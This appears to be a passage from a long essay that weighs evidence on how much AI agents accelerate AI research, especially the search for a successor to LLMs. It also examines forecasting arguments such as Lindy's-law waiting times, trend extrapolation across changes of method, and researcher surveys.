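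The evidence is easier to judge if we divide research into four steps. For the transformer, somebody first had to propose removing the recurrence from translation networks. People then had to implement the idea in code and tune it by choosing settings such as the number of layers. Finally, they had to recognise from early results that the idea deserved far more compute than most others. A field that could only implement and tune would keep improving the method it already had.

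### How much faster research has become

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, found that models from early 2025 slowed experienced programmers down, while more recent ones seem to speed them up (METR 2026). In its 2025 trial, 16 programmers took 19% longer on tasks where they could use AI, though they believed it had made them about 20% faster. The follow-up study with newer models was less reliable because some programmers declined to take part or kept some of their work out of it. METR thinks the true speed-up was probably larger than it measured.

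METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimates more directly that Anthropic now improves its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and a figure of 1.9 on Anthropic's own index of test scores. METR spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewed about 15 employees, according to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026). METR is confident that faster growth in compute doesn't explain the change, and tentatively attributes about 80% of the acceleration to AI.

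That would mean AI alone made progress about 1.7 times as fast, whether we take 80% of the extra speed (1 + 0.8 × 0.9) or 80% on a logarithmic scale (1.9^0.8). This fits Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report, which said AI had made research significantly faster but probably not twice as fast, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026). The system card for Anthropic's Haiku 5.5 had put the acceleration at 1.7 times. According to Infobae, METR explained that its own figure is higher because it included newer models that Anthropic hadn't released yet.

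The estimate is fragile. Lorica notes that it ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how the tests are analysed, and falls to 1.4 when models from other laboratories are included. The earlier period may also have been unusually slow, which would make the recent pace look better. Outsiders can't check METR's reasoning, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) quotes Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, defending the redactions on the grounds that the details could give others a roadmap for going faster. This is the kind of secrecy Chollet complained about, so Anthropic may be speeding up its own research while holding back everyone else's.

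Premise 1 is therefore probably true. But METR measured how fast LLMs are improving at tasks with clear answers, which is progress with the present method, so its results don't show whether premise 2 is true.

### Implementing and tuning

AI has changed implementation the most. Claude wrote more than 90% of the contributions to Anthropic's code in September 2026, according to a stock market filing described by Rai in *Anthropic's internal Claude usage value exceeds monthly employee costs*. In the third quarter of 2026, the average engineer contributed over 45 times as much code per day as in 2024.

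Such numbers don't establish a huge speed-up in research. Kwa (2026), of METR, started from an earlier eightfold increase in code and calculated that researchers' total output must have more than doubled. He assumed that each line was as good and as concise as before, and others at METR disagree with his conclusion. Tom's Hardware reports that Anthropic itself calls lines of code a poor measure and thinks the eightfold figure almost certainly overstates the real gain. If code rises 45-fold and the pace of progress only doubles, either much of the new code matters little or something other than writing code now limits research.

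People seem to be part of what holds it back. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that human review of code has become the constraint at Anthropic. Business Today's *Is AI squeezing entry level tech jobs?* reports that the agents, LLMs that use tools to carry out multi-step tasks, spend around 80% of their session time waiting for human input.

OpenAI reports something similar in *Research acceleration* (2026). The company says it now has an "automated research intern", a system that can do well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. By mid-August, agents were doing 3.1 workdays of work for every human workday in the research organisation. Several teams that held sessions to help researchers fix their experiments saw attendance fall in 2026, and one team stopped its sessions to work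 on other improvements. Researchers also ran more experiments per person than at any time since January 2025, though OpenAI notes that they had much more compute as well. In the most recent six months, people still had to intervene in over half of the agents' successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours.

Agents may be even better at tuning, because they can measure the result of each change and keep whatever helps. In one Anthropic test, a model tries to make training code run faster. Tom's Hardware reports that a skilled researcher needs four to eight hours to make the code four times as fast, while Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast.

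Anthropic also publishes an index of how much of its AI research Claude "leads". The share rose from under 1% in February 2026 to 26% in August. The index uses a scale from AL0, where AI isn't involved, to AL5, where it works without any human. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* explains that "leads" means AL4. At this level, Claude can complete most of a task from a high-level prompt while a person supervises. Claude can therefore "lead" research that somebody else chose, whereas a person who leads a project usually decides what to study. None of the measured work reached AL5.

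Anthropic built the index from Slack messages and other internal records. According to Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work*, the company acknowledges that there is no standard way to do this and that using AI to evaluate AI work is risky. The rise is probably too large to come from rating errors, but the index mainly shows that AI now does more of the implementing and tuning.

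### Proposing and recognising

There is much less evidence of AI doing the other two steps. OpenAI sorted its agents' output by type of work and found that every category grew between January and August 2026, but high-level planning remained a minimal share. The agents may have influenced plans anyway, since a good idea may take only one sentence to write down. But OpenAI says that people still set its research priorities and judge which ideas and results to pursue.

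Anthropic has tested judgement more directly. It took 129 moments from research projects and compared the next step that a researcher chose with the one that a model suggested. The best model's suggestion was better 64% of the time. However, Anthropic picked moments when the researcher's choice had room for improvement, so the result doesn't show that the model has better judgement than researchers in general. The models also only had to suggest the next step in an existing project, which is a much narrower task than proposing a new method.

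Agents propose better ideas when they can use a score to see which ideas worked. The Next Web reports that in an Anthropic experiment, agents recovered 97% of a performance gap, while two human researchers recovered 23%.

Recognising a good new method may turn out to be harder to automate than proposing one. In September 2026 OpenAI reported that about 10,000 agents had spent 88 hours producing a proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow. Sunehag (2026) discusses this case in *From Grind to Grasp* and notes that a proof found through a huge search may give mathematicians no method they can reuse. Mathematicians can still check whether a proof is correct, and software can check one written in a formal language, but nobody has a program that can check whether a strange new learning algorithm will work well in five years.

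If agents make it easy to produce ideas, recognising the good ones becomes a bigger problem. Suppose agents propose 1,000 new methods, one of which is good, and a small experiment gives a promising result for 80% of good methods and 5% of bad ones. About 50 bad methods will look promising, and somebody will have to run a larger experiment on each promising method to find out whether any of them is the good one. A small experiment can also make a good method look unimpressive, as happened with the transformer.

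According to McCandlish, METR concluded that AI can't yet make the most important contributions to model training on its own. So most of the evidence that premise 2 needs is missing for proposing and recognising new methods, although models may improve at these steps as they did at coding.

### Algorithms that machines found

Machines have already discovered some algorithms, including a few learning algorithms. How strongly this supports premise 2 depends on what the machines searched through and what people had decided beforehand.

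The least restricted search was AutoML-Zero, which Esteban Real and colleagues at Google published in 2020. It started with empty programs and evolved them by adding, removing and changing basic mathematical operations. Each program had one part that set up its memory, one that made predictions and one that learned from examples. The programs didn't have to use neural networks or gradient descent. Even on trivial tasks, a good program could be as rare as one in 10¹², but the search eventually found small neural networks that learned by backpropagation, a method researchers had known for decades.

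AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind announced in 2025, uses an LLM to suggest changes to a program. An automatic test scores each new version, and the system builds on the best ones. It found a way to multiply two 4 × 4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications. The best earlier method that also works on larger matrices, published by Volker Strassen in 1969, needed 49. AlphaEvolve also sped up an operation used in training Google's Gemini models by 23%, which cut their training time by 1%. In this case an LLM helped train the next LLM, but it did so by tuning an existing training process.

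The closest thing to a new method is a learning rule that Junhyuk Oh, David Silver and colleagues at Google DeepMind published in *Nature* in 2025. In reinforcement learning, people normally write the rule that changes an agent's behaviour and predictions after it tries something. Oh's team instead used a second neural network to calculate what the agent's outputs should have been. They trained this network on the experience of many agents playing 57 Atari games, adjusting the rule so that agents that learned by it would score higher. They didn't specify what some of the agent's predictions should mean, so training could determine how the rule used them. The resulting rule beat human-designed rules on those games and also did well on games it hadn't been trained on.

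| Search | What it could change | What people fixed beforehand |
|---|---|---|
| AutoML-Zero | Nearly every operation in a short program | The three-part structure, the tasks and the score |
| AlphaEvolve | Marked parts of a program | The problem, the starting program and the score |
| The learned rule | What an agent's outputs should move towards | Deep networks, gradient descent, the games and the score |

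Oh's rule is new, but it still works within deep reinforcement learning, and the team found it without using an LLM. So it shows that machine learning can produce better learning procedures, but not that LLMs would find them.

All three searches needed a score. Nobody has one for general AI as a whole, and if Goertzel is right that ability appears only when most of the parts are in place, a search that rewards ability would have nothing to guide it until then. But some of the missing parts are easier to score. Dohare and Sutton measured how well a network still learned after 2,000 tasks, and that measure could guide a search for a rule that lets a network keep learning indefinitely. For problems like this one, premise 2 looks plausible even if AI systems remain poor judges of what is worth working on.

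### Byrnes's reply

Byrnes accepts that LLMs will probably help to find the next method. But in *Foom & Doom 1* he writes that researchers have always had helpful tools, like PyTorch (a library for building neural networks), arXiv (a website for sharing papers) and Google, and he doesn't expect LLMs to be fundamentally different. Some experts at a workshop described in CSET's *When AI Builds AI* likewise saw AI in research as a mundane extension of existing software tools.

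This reply doesn't contradict the argument. PyTorch calculates gradients automatically, so researchers don't have to derive and program them by hand. If that saved the field a year, it brought general AI a year closer, even if it was an ordinary tool. Byrnes's claim is about the size of the speedup, which he doesn't try to quantify.

His reply already looks out of date on implementing. With PyTorch, somebody still has to work out what code to write, whereas an agent can take a short description of a task, write the code, run it and fix the errors. The evidence so far supports him on proposing and recognising, because people still choose the problems and decide which results matter.

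The researchers Byrnes has in mind work with small models and need little compute, so faster coding might help them more than it helps a large laboratory whose experiments take weeks to run. But LLMs do best on code that resembles their training data, and code for a really different algorithm would resemble it least, so the benefit could also be smaller. Byrnes's test with an invented programming language, described earlier, would give some idea of how much this matters.

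He also says that even if LLMs discover the new method more or less by themselves, he isn't sure he would care, because he wants to prepare for what happens after the discovery. That makes sense for his work on safety, but he concedes the point at issue here, because LLMs that discover the next method have contributed to it, even if the method doesn't use them afterwards.

### What limits discovery

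Even a large speed-up in some steps may have a small effect on the whole. This is known as Amdahl's law, after the computer engineer Gene Amdahl. Suppose AI makes implementing ten times as fast and tuning four times as fast, but doesn't help with the other steps. The total then depends on how researchers would otherwise spend their time:

| Step | Share of time when improving LLMs | Share of time when looking for a new method | Speed-up |
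|---|---|---|---|
| Implementing | 50% | 25% | 10 times |
| Tuning | 25% | 15% | 4 times |
| Proposing | 10% | 25% | None |
| Recognising | 15% | 35% | None |
| Whole process | | | 2.8 times for LLMs, 1.5 times for a new method |

These shares are invented, but they show how the same tools could nearly triple the pace of one kind of research and raise it by only half in the other. If the new method would otherwise take ten years, the tools would cut that to 6.6. The 3.4 years saved are more than the year-and-a-half delay in the earlier example of diversion. But even instant coding and tuning would save only about seven more months, because proposing and recognising would still take six years.

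The calculation assumes that researchers' time is the only limit. If half of the ten years were spent waiting for something AI can't speed up, such as cheaper chips or new results about the brain, the saving would fall to 1.7 years. In Papert's terms, AI helps most with a people barrier and may not help with a theory barrier at all.

Compute is scarce in the large laboratories. In August 2026 OpenAI restricted work on its Astra model for security reasons, and the compute used for certain training experiments with models of that class fell by 59% in a week. Experiments with other models used about 85% of the freed compute. OpenAI expects that compute may become a more important limit as other limits disappear. METR saw no evidence of major obstacles in compute, data or algorithms over the next year, but Infobae notes that METR changed its mind several times during the assessment and isn't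 confident in the conclusion.

Some people expect a feedback loop to overcome these limits, because faster research produces better AI, which speeds up research again. The strength of the loop depends on how quickly improvements get harder to find. If each round makes research 1.3 times as fast but the next improvement takes 1.5 times as much work, each round takes 15% longer than the last. If the next improvement takes only 1.2 times as much work, each round is about 8% shorter.

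Under Sunehag's strict test for such a loop, each system must help produce a successor that can make comparable improvements with less work. He points out that progress can speed up even when systems fail this test. Agents might double a laboratory's pace while using far more machine computation for each improvement than people and machines together used before. METR's estimate is about pace, so it doesn't show that Anthropic's systems pass the test.

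Even a strong loop of AI systems improving AI may not lead to a different method. *From AGI to ASI*, which looks at how AI might develop after general AI, lists recursive improvement and changes of method as separate paths, though both could happen at once. A loop that rewards each LLM for improving the next one could produce excellent LLMs without ever testing another method.

### An experiment on the second premise

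Researchers could test premise 2 by comparing the two kinds of work. Organisers would prepare 40 small learning problems on which ordinary training gets stuck. Careful tuning would be enough for 20 of them. The other 20 would need a different learning procedure, which the organisers had found but not published, so no LLM could have read about it.

The organisers would then randomly assign teams of researchers to work with current agents or with only the tools of 2021. All teams would have the same compute. Nobody would tell them which kind of problem they had, so they would have to recognise when to stop tuning and look for something new.

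Suppose teams without agents take 20 days on both kinds of problem. If agents cut this to 10 days for the tuning problems but only to 19 for the problems that need a new method, they hardly speed up the search for new methods. If both fall to 10 days, premise 2 is true at least for small discoveries. Some agents should also work alone, which would show how much of the success depends on people's judgement.

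The hardest part would be finding 20 unpublished learning procedures. Any that the organisers can find may be much easier than the one general AI needs. Researchers might also refuse to work without AI, as some programmers may have done in METR's study.

A different version would use a historical change of method. Developers could train an LLM only on text from before 2014, give it a translation system of that time and see whether it came up with attention or the transformer. They would have to make sure that the training data included no later text. A success would be strong evidence for premise 2, but a failure would be only weak evidence about today's systems, because the model might have failed for lack of training data.

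## What follows for forecasts of general AI

Even if AI agents halve the time researchers need to find the next method, we can't tell when they will find it, because we don't know how long the search would take without the agents. A forecaster needs other evidence, such as the trend in LLM progress.

### What drives the trend

*From AGI to ASI* splits the growth of "effective compute", which treats a more efficient algorithm as if it were extra hardware, into three parts:

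| Source of growth | Growth per year | Share of the total (logarithmic) |
|---|---|---|
| More calculation per dollar | 1.5 times | 17% |
| More spending on hardware | 2.5 times | 38% |
| More efficient algorithms | 3 times | 45% |
| Together | about 11 times | 100% |

The price of calculation has fallen at about this rate for six decades, so LLMs can't have caused most of the decline. If general AI also depends on cheaper calculation, extrapolating the LLM trend could correctly predict when it arrives, even if LLM research contributed nothing to it.

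The forecast would be much worse if only some of these sources carried over. If a laboratory gave a new method the same chips and the same growing budget but didn't make the method's algorithms more efficient, its effective compute would grow about 53 times over three years, compared with about 1,400 times for LLMs. So before extending the LLM trend past a change of method, a forecaster needs to estimate how much of the growth would carry over.

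### Alexander's waiting time

Alexander's own estimate doesn't depend on such a view. In *New Paradigms Won't Save You*, he estimates how soon to expect a method as revolutionary as the transformer with Lindy's law, the rule of thumb that something will last about as long again as it has lasted so far.

The rule has a simple derivation. Suppose we look at the leading method at a random moment, when it has led for T years. The fraction of its total time in the lead that has already passed is equally likely to be anything between 0 and 1. A successor will arrive within x years if that fraction is at least T/(T + x), and the chance of this is

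**1 − T/(T + x) = x/(T + x)**

Alexander counts nine years since the transformer and sixteen since modern deep learning, which gives these waiting times from 2026:

| Chance of a successor | As big as the transformer (T = 9) | As big as deep learning (T = 16) |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 3 years | 5 years |
| 50% | 9 years | 16 years |
| 75% | 27 years | 48 years |

He emphasises the top row. People who think general AI needs a new method should still give a 25% chance that somebody develops it within three to five years, which is about as long as people who believe in LLMs expect to wait. But the bottom row follows from the same formula, so anyone who accepts the 25% chance of a new method by 2029 should also accept a 25% chance that it won't come before 2053.

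In *The Sigmoids Won't Save You*, Alexander defends the rule with an example about geysers. You would be amazed to see a geyser erupt in the next hour if it last erupted 100,000 years ago, but not if it last erupted ten minutes ago. The astrophysicist J. Richard Gott reasoned this way about the Berlin Wall in 1969, when it was eight years old. He gave it a 50% chance of lasting between 2⅔ and 24 more years, and it fell 20 years later.

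The rule is meant for complete ignorance, and Alexander says that understanding the process behind a trend is better. We know something about AI, and we aren't looking at it at a random moment. People started asking what will replace LLMs because LLMs had become so successful, and it's hard to say whether that makes a successor more or less likely to arrive soon.

### If general AI needs more than one change

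The estimate is for the next big invention, which may not be enough for general AI. People once hoped that deep learning would be enough, but critics of LLMs think it is not enough even with the transformer.

The following table extends Alexander's formula to cases he doesn't calculate himself. It is only an illustration. Each change is as big as the transformer, with T = 9, and the waiting times are independent.

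| What general AI needs | 25% chance | 50% chance |
|---|---|---|
| Either of two possible changes | 1.4 years | 4 years |
| One particular change | 3 years | 9 years |
| Two changes, with work on both at once | 9 years | 22 years |
| Two changes, with work on one after the other | 12 years | 28 years |

If general AI needs two changes at once, the chance is (x/(T + x))². That chance takes nine years to reach 25%, by which time the chance for a single change would be 50%. Alexander's conclusion that general AI could still arrive in the late 2020s or early 2030s therefore depends heavily on its needing only one change.

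Multiplying the chances of many steps can easily make a forecast too low. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders (2023), in *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely*, multiply the chances of ten events and get 0.4%. They admit that a framework that multiplies ten probabilities is "almost fated to produce low odds". Even if each of ten steps has an 80% chance, the product is only 11%. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders reply that they estimated each chance assuming the earlier steps had succeeded, and that their steps don't assume a particular algorithm.

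The estimate in "Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely" is weak evidence about which method general AI will use. The paper gives a 60% chance that somebody invents the algorithms and a 40% chance that somebody then finds a way for AI to learn faster than people do. If both chances were 100%, the total would still be only 1.7%. The estimate is low mostly because the paper sets a demanding goal, AI that can do nearly all valuable work at or below the cost of a person, and assumes that this requires such things as cheap robots, many more chip factories and no major war.

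### When to start the clock

The result also depends on which event we count from:

| Starting event | Years before 2026 | 25% chance | 50% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning models (2024) | 2 | 8 months | 2 years |
| Transformer (2017) | 9 | 3 years | 9 years |
| Modern deep learning (2010) | 16 | 5 years | 16 years |
| Popular use of backpropagation (1986) | 40 | 13 years | 40 years |
| Perceptron (1958) | 68 | 23 years | 68 years |

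The choice of row depends on how deep the change has to go, and the critics and Alexander disagree about that. LeCun would keep deep learning, so the transformer row fits his view. Byrnes wants a new learning algorithm, which suggests the backpropagation row. Yet he and Alexander hardly disagree about dates, and his guess of 5 to 25 years is much closer to the transformer row, where the middle half of the probability runs from 3 to 27 years.

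Each row also rests on a single observation, the time since the last event. We can use more of the history. Alexander's list has three landmarks after the perceptron, up to and including the transformer (1967, 2010 and 2017), or one every 23 years. If such landmarks arrived at random at that average rate, the next one would have a 25% chance of arriving within six and a half years and a 50% chance within sixteen. But the gaps were 9, 43 and 7 years, so a steady rate doesn't describe them well either.

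Someone who applied Lindy's law in 1976 would have expected the next landmark in nine years, but it took 34. In 2016 the same method would have given an expected wait of six years, and the next landmark came after one. Neither outcome refutes the rule, which gives both a fair chance and is so vague that almost nothing could refute it.

Alexander considers whether the wait might be longer because researchers have already found the easy ideas, which would make the next method harder to discover. He replies that fields also gain researchers, which usually keeps the time between advances about constant, and that AI has gained them at an unprecedented rate. He also expects AI systems to help, so he thinks Lindy's law gives a useful upper bound on the wait.

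The history of computer chips supports the first part of this reply. Nicholas Bloom and colleagues found in 2020 that doubling the density of a chip took more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s, and that companies kept up the pace by hiring more of them. But those researchers were all working on denser chips, while most of AI's new researchers work on deep learning, and AI systems have mainly been shown to help with improving LLMs. If the next method is not a form of deep learning, the search for it may have grown much less than the field, so "upper bound" is too strong.

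The other reason is that a new method may take time to become useful after somebody invents it. Alexander's reply, described earlier, is that laboratories already have the compute to scale it up. If the method still needed two years of tinkering, the 25% point would move from 2029 to 2031. The same delay would hardly matter to someone looking at the 75% point.

### Whether a trend continues when the method changes

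Alexander also suggests extending the LLM trend and ignoring changes of method. This works only if a new method starts where LLMs stop and keeps "going at the same rate".

The arrival of reasoning models in September 2024 allows a small test. The Epoch Capabilities Index combines the results of many benchmarks into one scale, on which Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* estimates that the best score rose by 8.3 points a year before April 2024 and by 15.5 points a year afterwards, about 90% faster. But progress may have become anywhere from 1.3 to 3.1 times as fast, and the change may have come at any time between March 2023 and August 2024.

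All of those dates are before the first reasoning model. The method could explain this, because it required the two trend lines to meet, so a sudden jump in September 2024 could look like an earlier change in slope. In a later analysis, with data up to September 2026, Epoch AI fitted separate lines and found gains of 6 points a year for models without reasoning and 14 for reasoning models. In September 2024, the line for reasoning models was 4.7 points above the other line, which is about nine months of progress at the slower rate.

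So the new models didn't start where the old ones stopped, and they improved at a different rate. Extending the old line to September 2026 would have predicted a score of about 145, but GPT-6 Astra scored 166, according to Epoch AI's *AI software progress*. The line for reasoning models, fitted to releases up to June 2026, gives 165.3 for early September. Extending a trend was therefore accurate to within a point over three months without a change of method, but about 21 points too low when the method changed. The miss still supports Alexander's wider argument, because progress sped up when critics would have expected a delay.

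But reasoning models were a small change, since they are still transformers that learn to predict text. Epoch's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) also reports the acceleration on only three of four measures, and those three mostly cover mathematics and programming, where a computer can check the answers. Progress didn't speed up on the fourth, WeirdML, a set of unusual machine learning tasks that allows five attempts and no outside tools. However, the comparison had only about a year of earlier data. If general AI needs abilities that can't be checked automatically, progress toward it may not have sped up.

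It isn't clear what "the same rate" means on such an index. *General capability* compares the index to IQ, where the step from 115 to 130 isn't really the same amount of intelligence as the step from 85 to 100. The size of a point depends on the statistical model, and developers and test designers respond to each other. A steady rise of 14 points a year could therefore occur while progress in whatever we care about is slowing down or speeding up.

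### Chips and aeroplanes

Moore's law, the steady doubling of the number of transistors on a chip, is the best precedent for a trend that continued across changes of method. Chip makers switched to a different type of transistor in the 1980s and changed the transistor's shape from flat to fin-like in the 2010s, and the price of computation kept falling.

Chenming Hu's group at Berkeley developed the fin-shaped transistor in the late 1990s, more than ten years before Intel announced its first chips with it in 2011. The trend looks smooth because work on the replacement started long before the industry adopted it. The few months that Alexander allows for replacing LLMs would be enough only if AI's equivalent of Hu's transistor were already nearly finished.

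The rapid rise in processor clock speeds, another trend in the same industry, did stop. Speeds rose from about 1 MHz in the mid-1970s to almost 4 GHz in 2004, but twenty years later the fastest desktop chips reached only about 6 GHz. Chip makers put several processors on each chip instead, which kept making calculation cheaper but didn't help programs that must run one step at a time. A forecaster who extended both trends in 2000 would have been right about the cost of calculation but badly wrong about clock speed.

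Alexander's own example, the airspeed record, gives reasons to expect both continued progress and delays. The record rose through several generations of engines, from propellers to turbojets to ramjets, and each new type took over as the previous one reached its limit. Then the record stopped at about 3,500 km/h, because nobody had enough reason to pay for anything better. The rocket-powered X-15 had flown about twice as fast in 1967, but a bomber had to carry it into the air, so its flights didn't count towards the record. A successor to LLMs might likewise exist for years before anyone builds it at full size, if it costs a lot and LLMs are good enough for most customers.

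The chip industry may be a better comparison for AI in the 2020s than AI's own history, which is less encouraging. Progress slowed in the long gap between perceptrons and backpropagation, but AI was then a tiny field with no customers waiting for the next product.

*The Sigmoids Won't Save You* also lists forecasts that went wrong by predicting that a trend would flatten sooner than it did. Official forecasts of solar power kept predicting a slowdown that didn't come, and in early 2026 a team from Wharton predicted that AI's progress on long tasks would level off, just before a new model exceeded their predicted curve. These examples are good reasons not to announce the end of a trend without evidence. But Alexander picked these forecasts because they failed, so they don't show how often such forecasts fail. His own rule gives a 22% chance that the trend in AI, which he dates from 2019, will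 end within two years.

### Counting unsolved problems

Some forecasters ignore trends and list what AI still can't do. The six problems described earlier, from planning in nested steps to reliability, are one such list. A panel of 24 researchers named a partly different set in a report for the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI, 2025). Their list included causal reasoning and a memory for particular events, according to The Decoder's *Most AI researchers are skeptical about language models achieving AGI*. Planning and continual learning appear on both lists.

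A list like this is useful because it makes people say what they think is missing. But one new idea may solve several of the problems, so counting them doesn't show how many new ideas general AI needs. If each of the six problems needed its own change as big as the transformer, the formula above would give a 25% chance of solving them all within 35 years and a 50% chance within 73. If one idea solved all six, those times would fall to 3 and 9 years. In 2015, translation, summarising and answering questions were separate problems with separate systems, and one LLM now does all three. A forecaster who had added up the time needed to solve each one separately would have been much too pessimistic.

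A list can also be too short, because some problems appear only later, as they did with self-driving cars.

It's also hard to tell when an item is solved, because people may be asking about an ability or the mechanism behind it. Suppose an AI agent works in an office for six months. It writes notes every evening and reads them every morning, and by the end it does the job far better. Its employer would say that it has learned, but Byrnes would say that it hasn't learned in the way that matters, because its weights haven't changed. If a fresh copy of the agent did the job equally well when given the notes, all the learning would be in the notes. That would settle the question about mechanism, but people would still disagree about whether notes are enough for general AI.

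The amount of language a child hears is a natural standard for learning from few examples. In the BabyLM Challenge, a competition that began in 2023, researchers train language models on no more than 100 million words. A model that reached the ability of a 13-year-old under this limit would clearly have solved the problem of learning from few examples, while one that only learned good grammar would not.

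Planning has no such standard. METR measures the length of tasks that an AI system can complete with a 50% success rate, based on how long a skilled person needs for them. Globaia reports that this length rose from 2 seconds in 2019 to about 17 hours in April 2026, though METR considers measurements above 16 hours less reliable. A 17-hour task is hard to finish without planning in nested steps, so there has been real progress. But people also plan projects that last for years, and no particular number of hours would mean that planning was solved.

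It would help if sceptics named a test for each item before they saw the result. Chollet did something like this before he shortened his forecast. If a sceptic names no test in advance, we can't tell whether new systems are still failing or the sceptic has raised the standard.

### What researchers say about method

The best-known survey on this question comes from the same AAAI report. Of its 475 respondents, 76% said that scaling up current AI approaches was "unlikely" or "very unlikely" to produce general AI, as TechSpot also reports. According to van der Weij, 67% of respondents were academics and 19% worked in companies.

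"Current approaches" here includes everything from LLMs to reinforcement learning, although people often cite this result as a verdict on LLMs and The Decoder's headline is about language models. "Scaling up" leaves out new ideas, such as a better memory, so somebody who thinks an LLM with a better memory would be general AI could fairly answer "very unlikely". Alexander's imagined opponent, who wants a completely new method, could give the same answer. The result doesn't distinguish between these two people, although they disagree about nearly everything in this debate.

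The 76% is a share of respondents, not a probability. If those respondents gave scaling a 20% chance on average and everyone else gave it 70%, the average chance would be 32%. The 20% and 70% are invented, because the published result doesn't include the respondents' probabilities.

The sample is also mostly academic, while companies build the largest systems. Academics may be less biased because they have less money at stake, but they see less of what the companies are trying. The respondents answered no later than March 2025, when the best score on Epoch's index was about 145, so some may have changed their minds since.

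AAAI's team returned to general AI in December 2025 with a video discussion among experts rather than a new survey, according to AIhub's *AAAI 2025 presidential panel on the future of AI research* (2025).

In a more useful survey, researchers would assume that scaling fails and estimate how many new ideas general AI would then need, how much of today's software and data it would reuse, and how much later it would arrive if nobody had built LLMs. The 76% might agree on very little. Someone certain that scaling will fail could still accept Alexander's waiting time, and so give the missing method a 25% chance of arriving by 2029.
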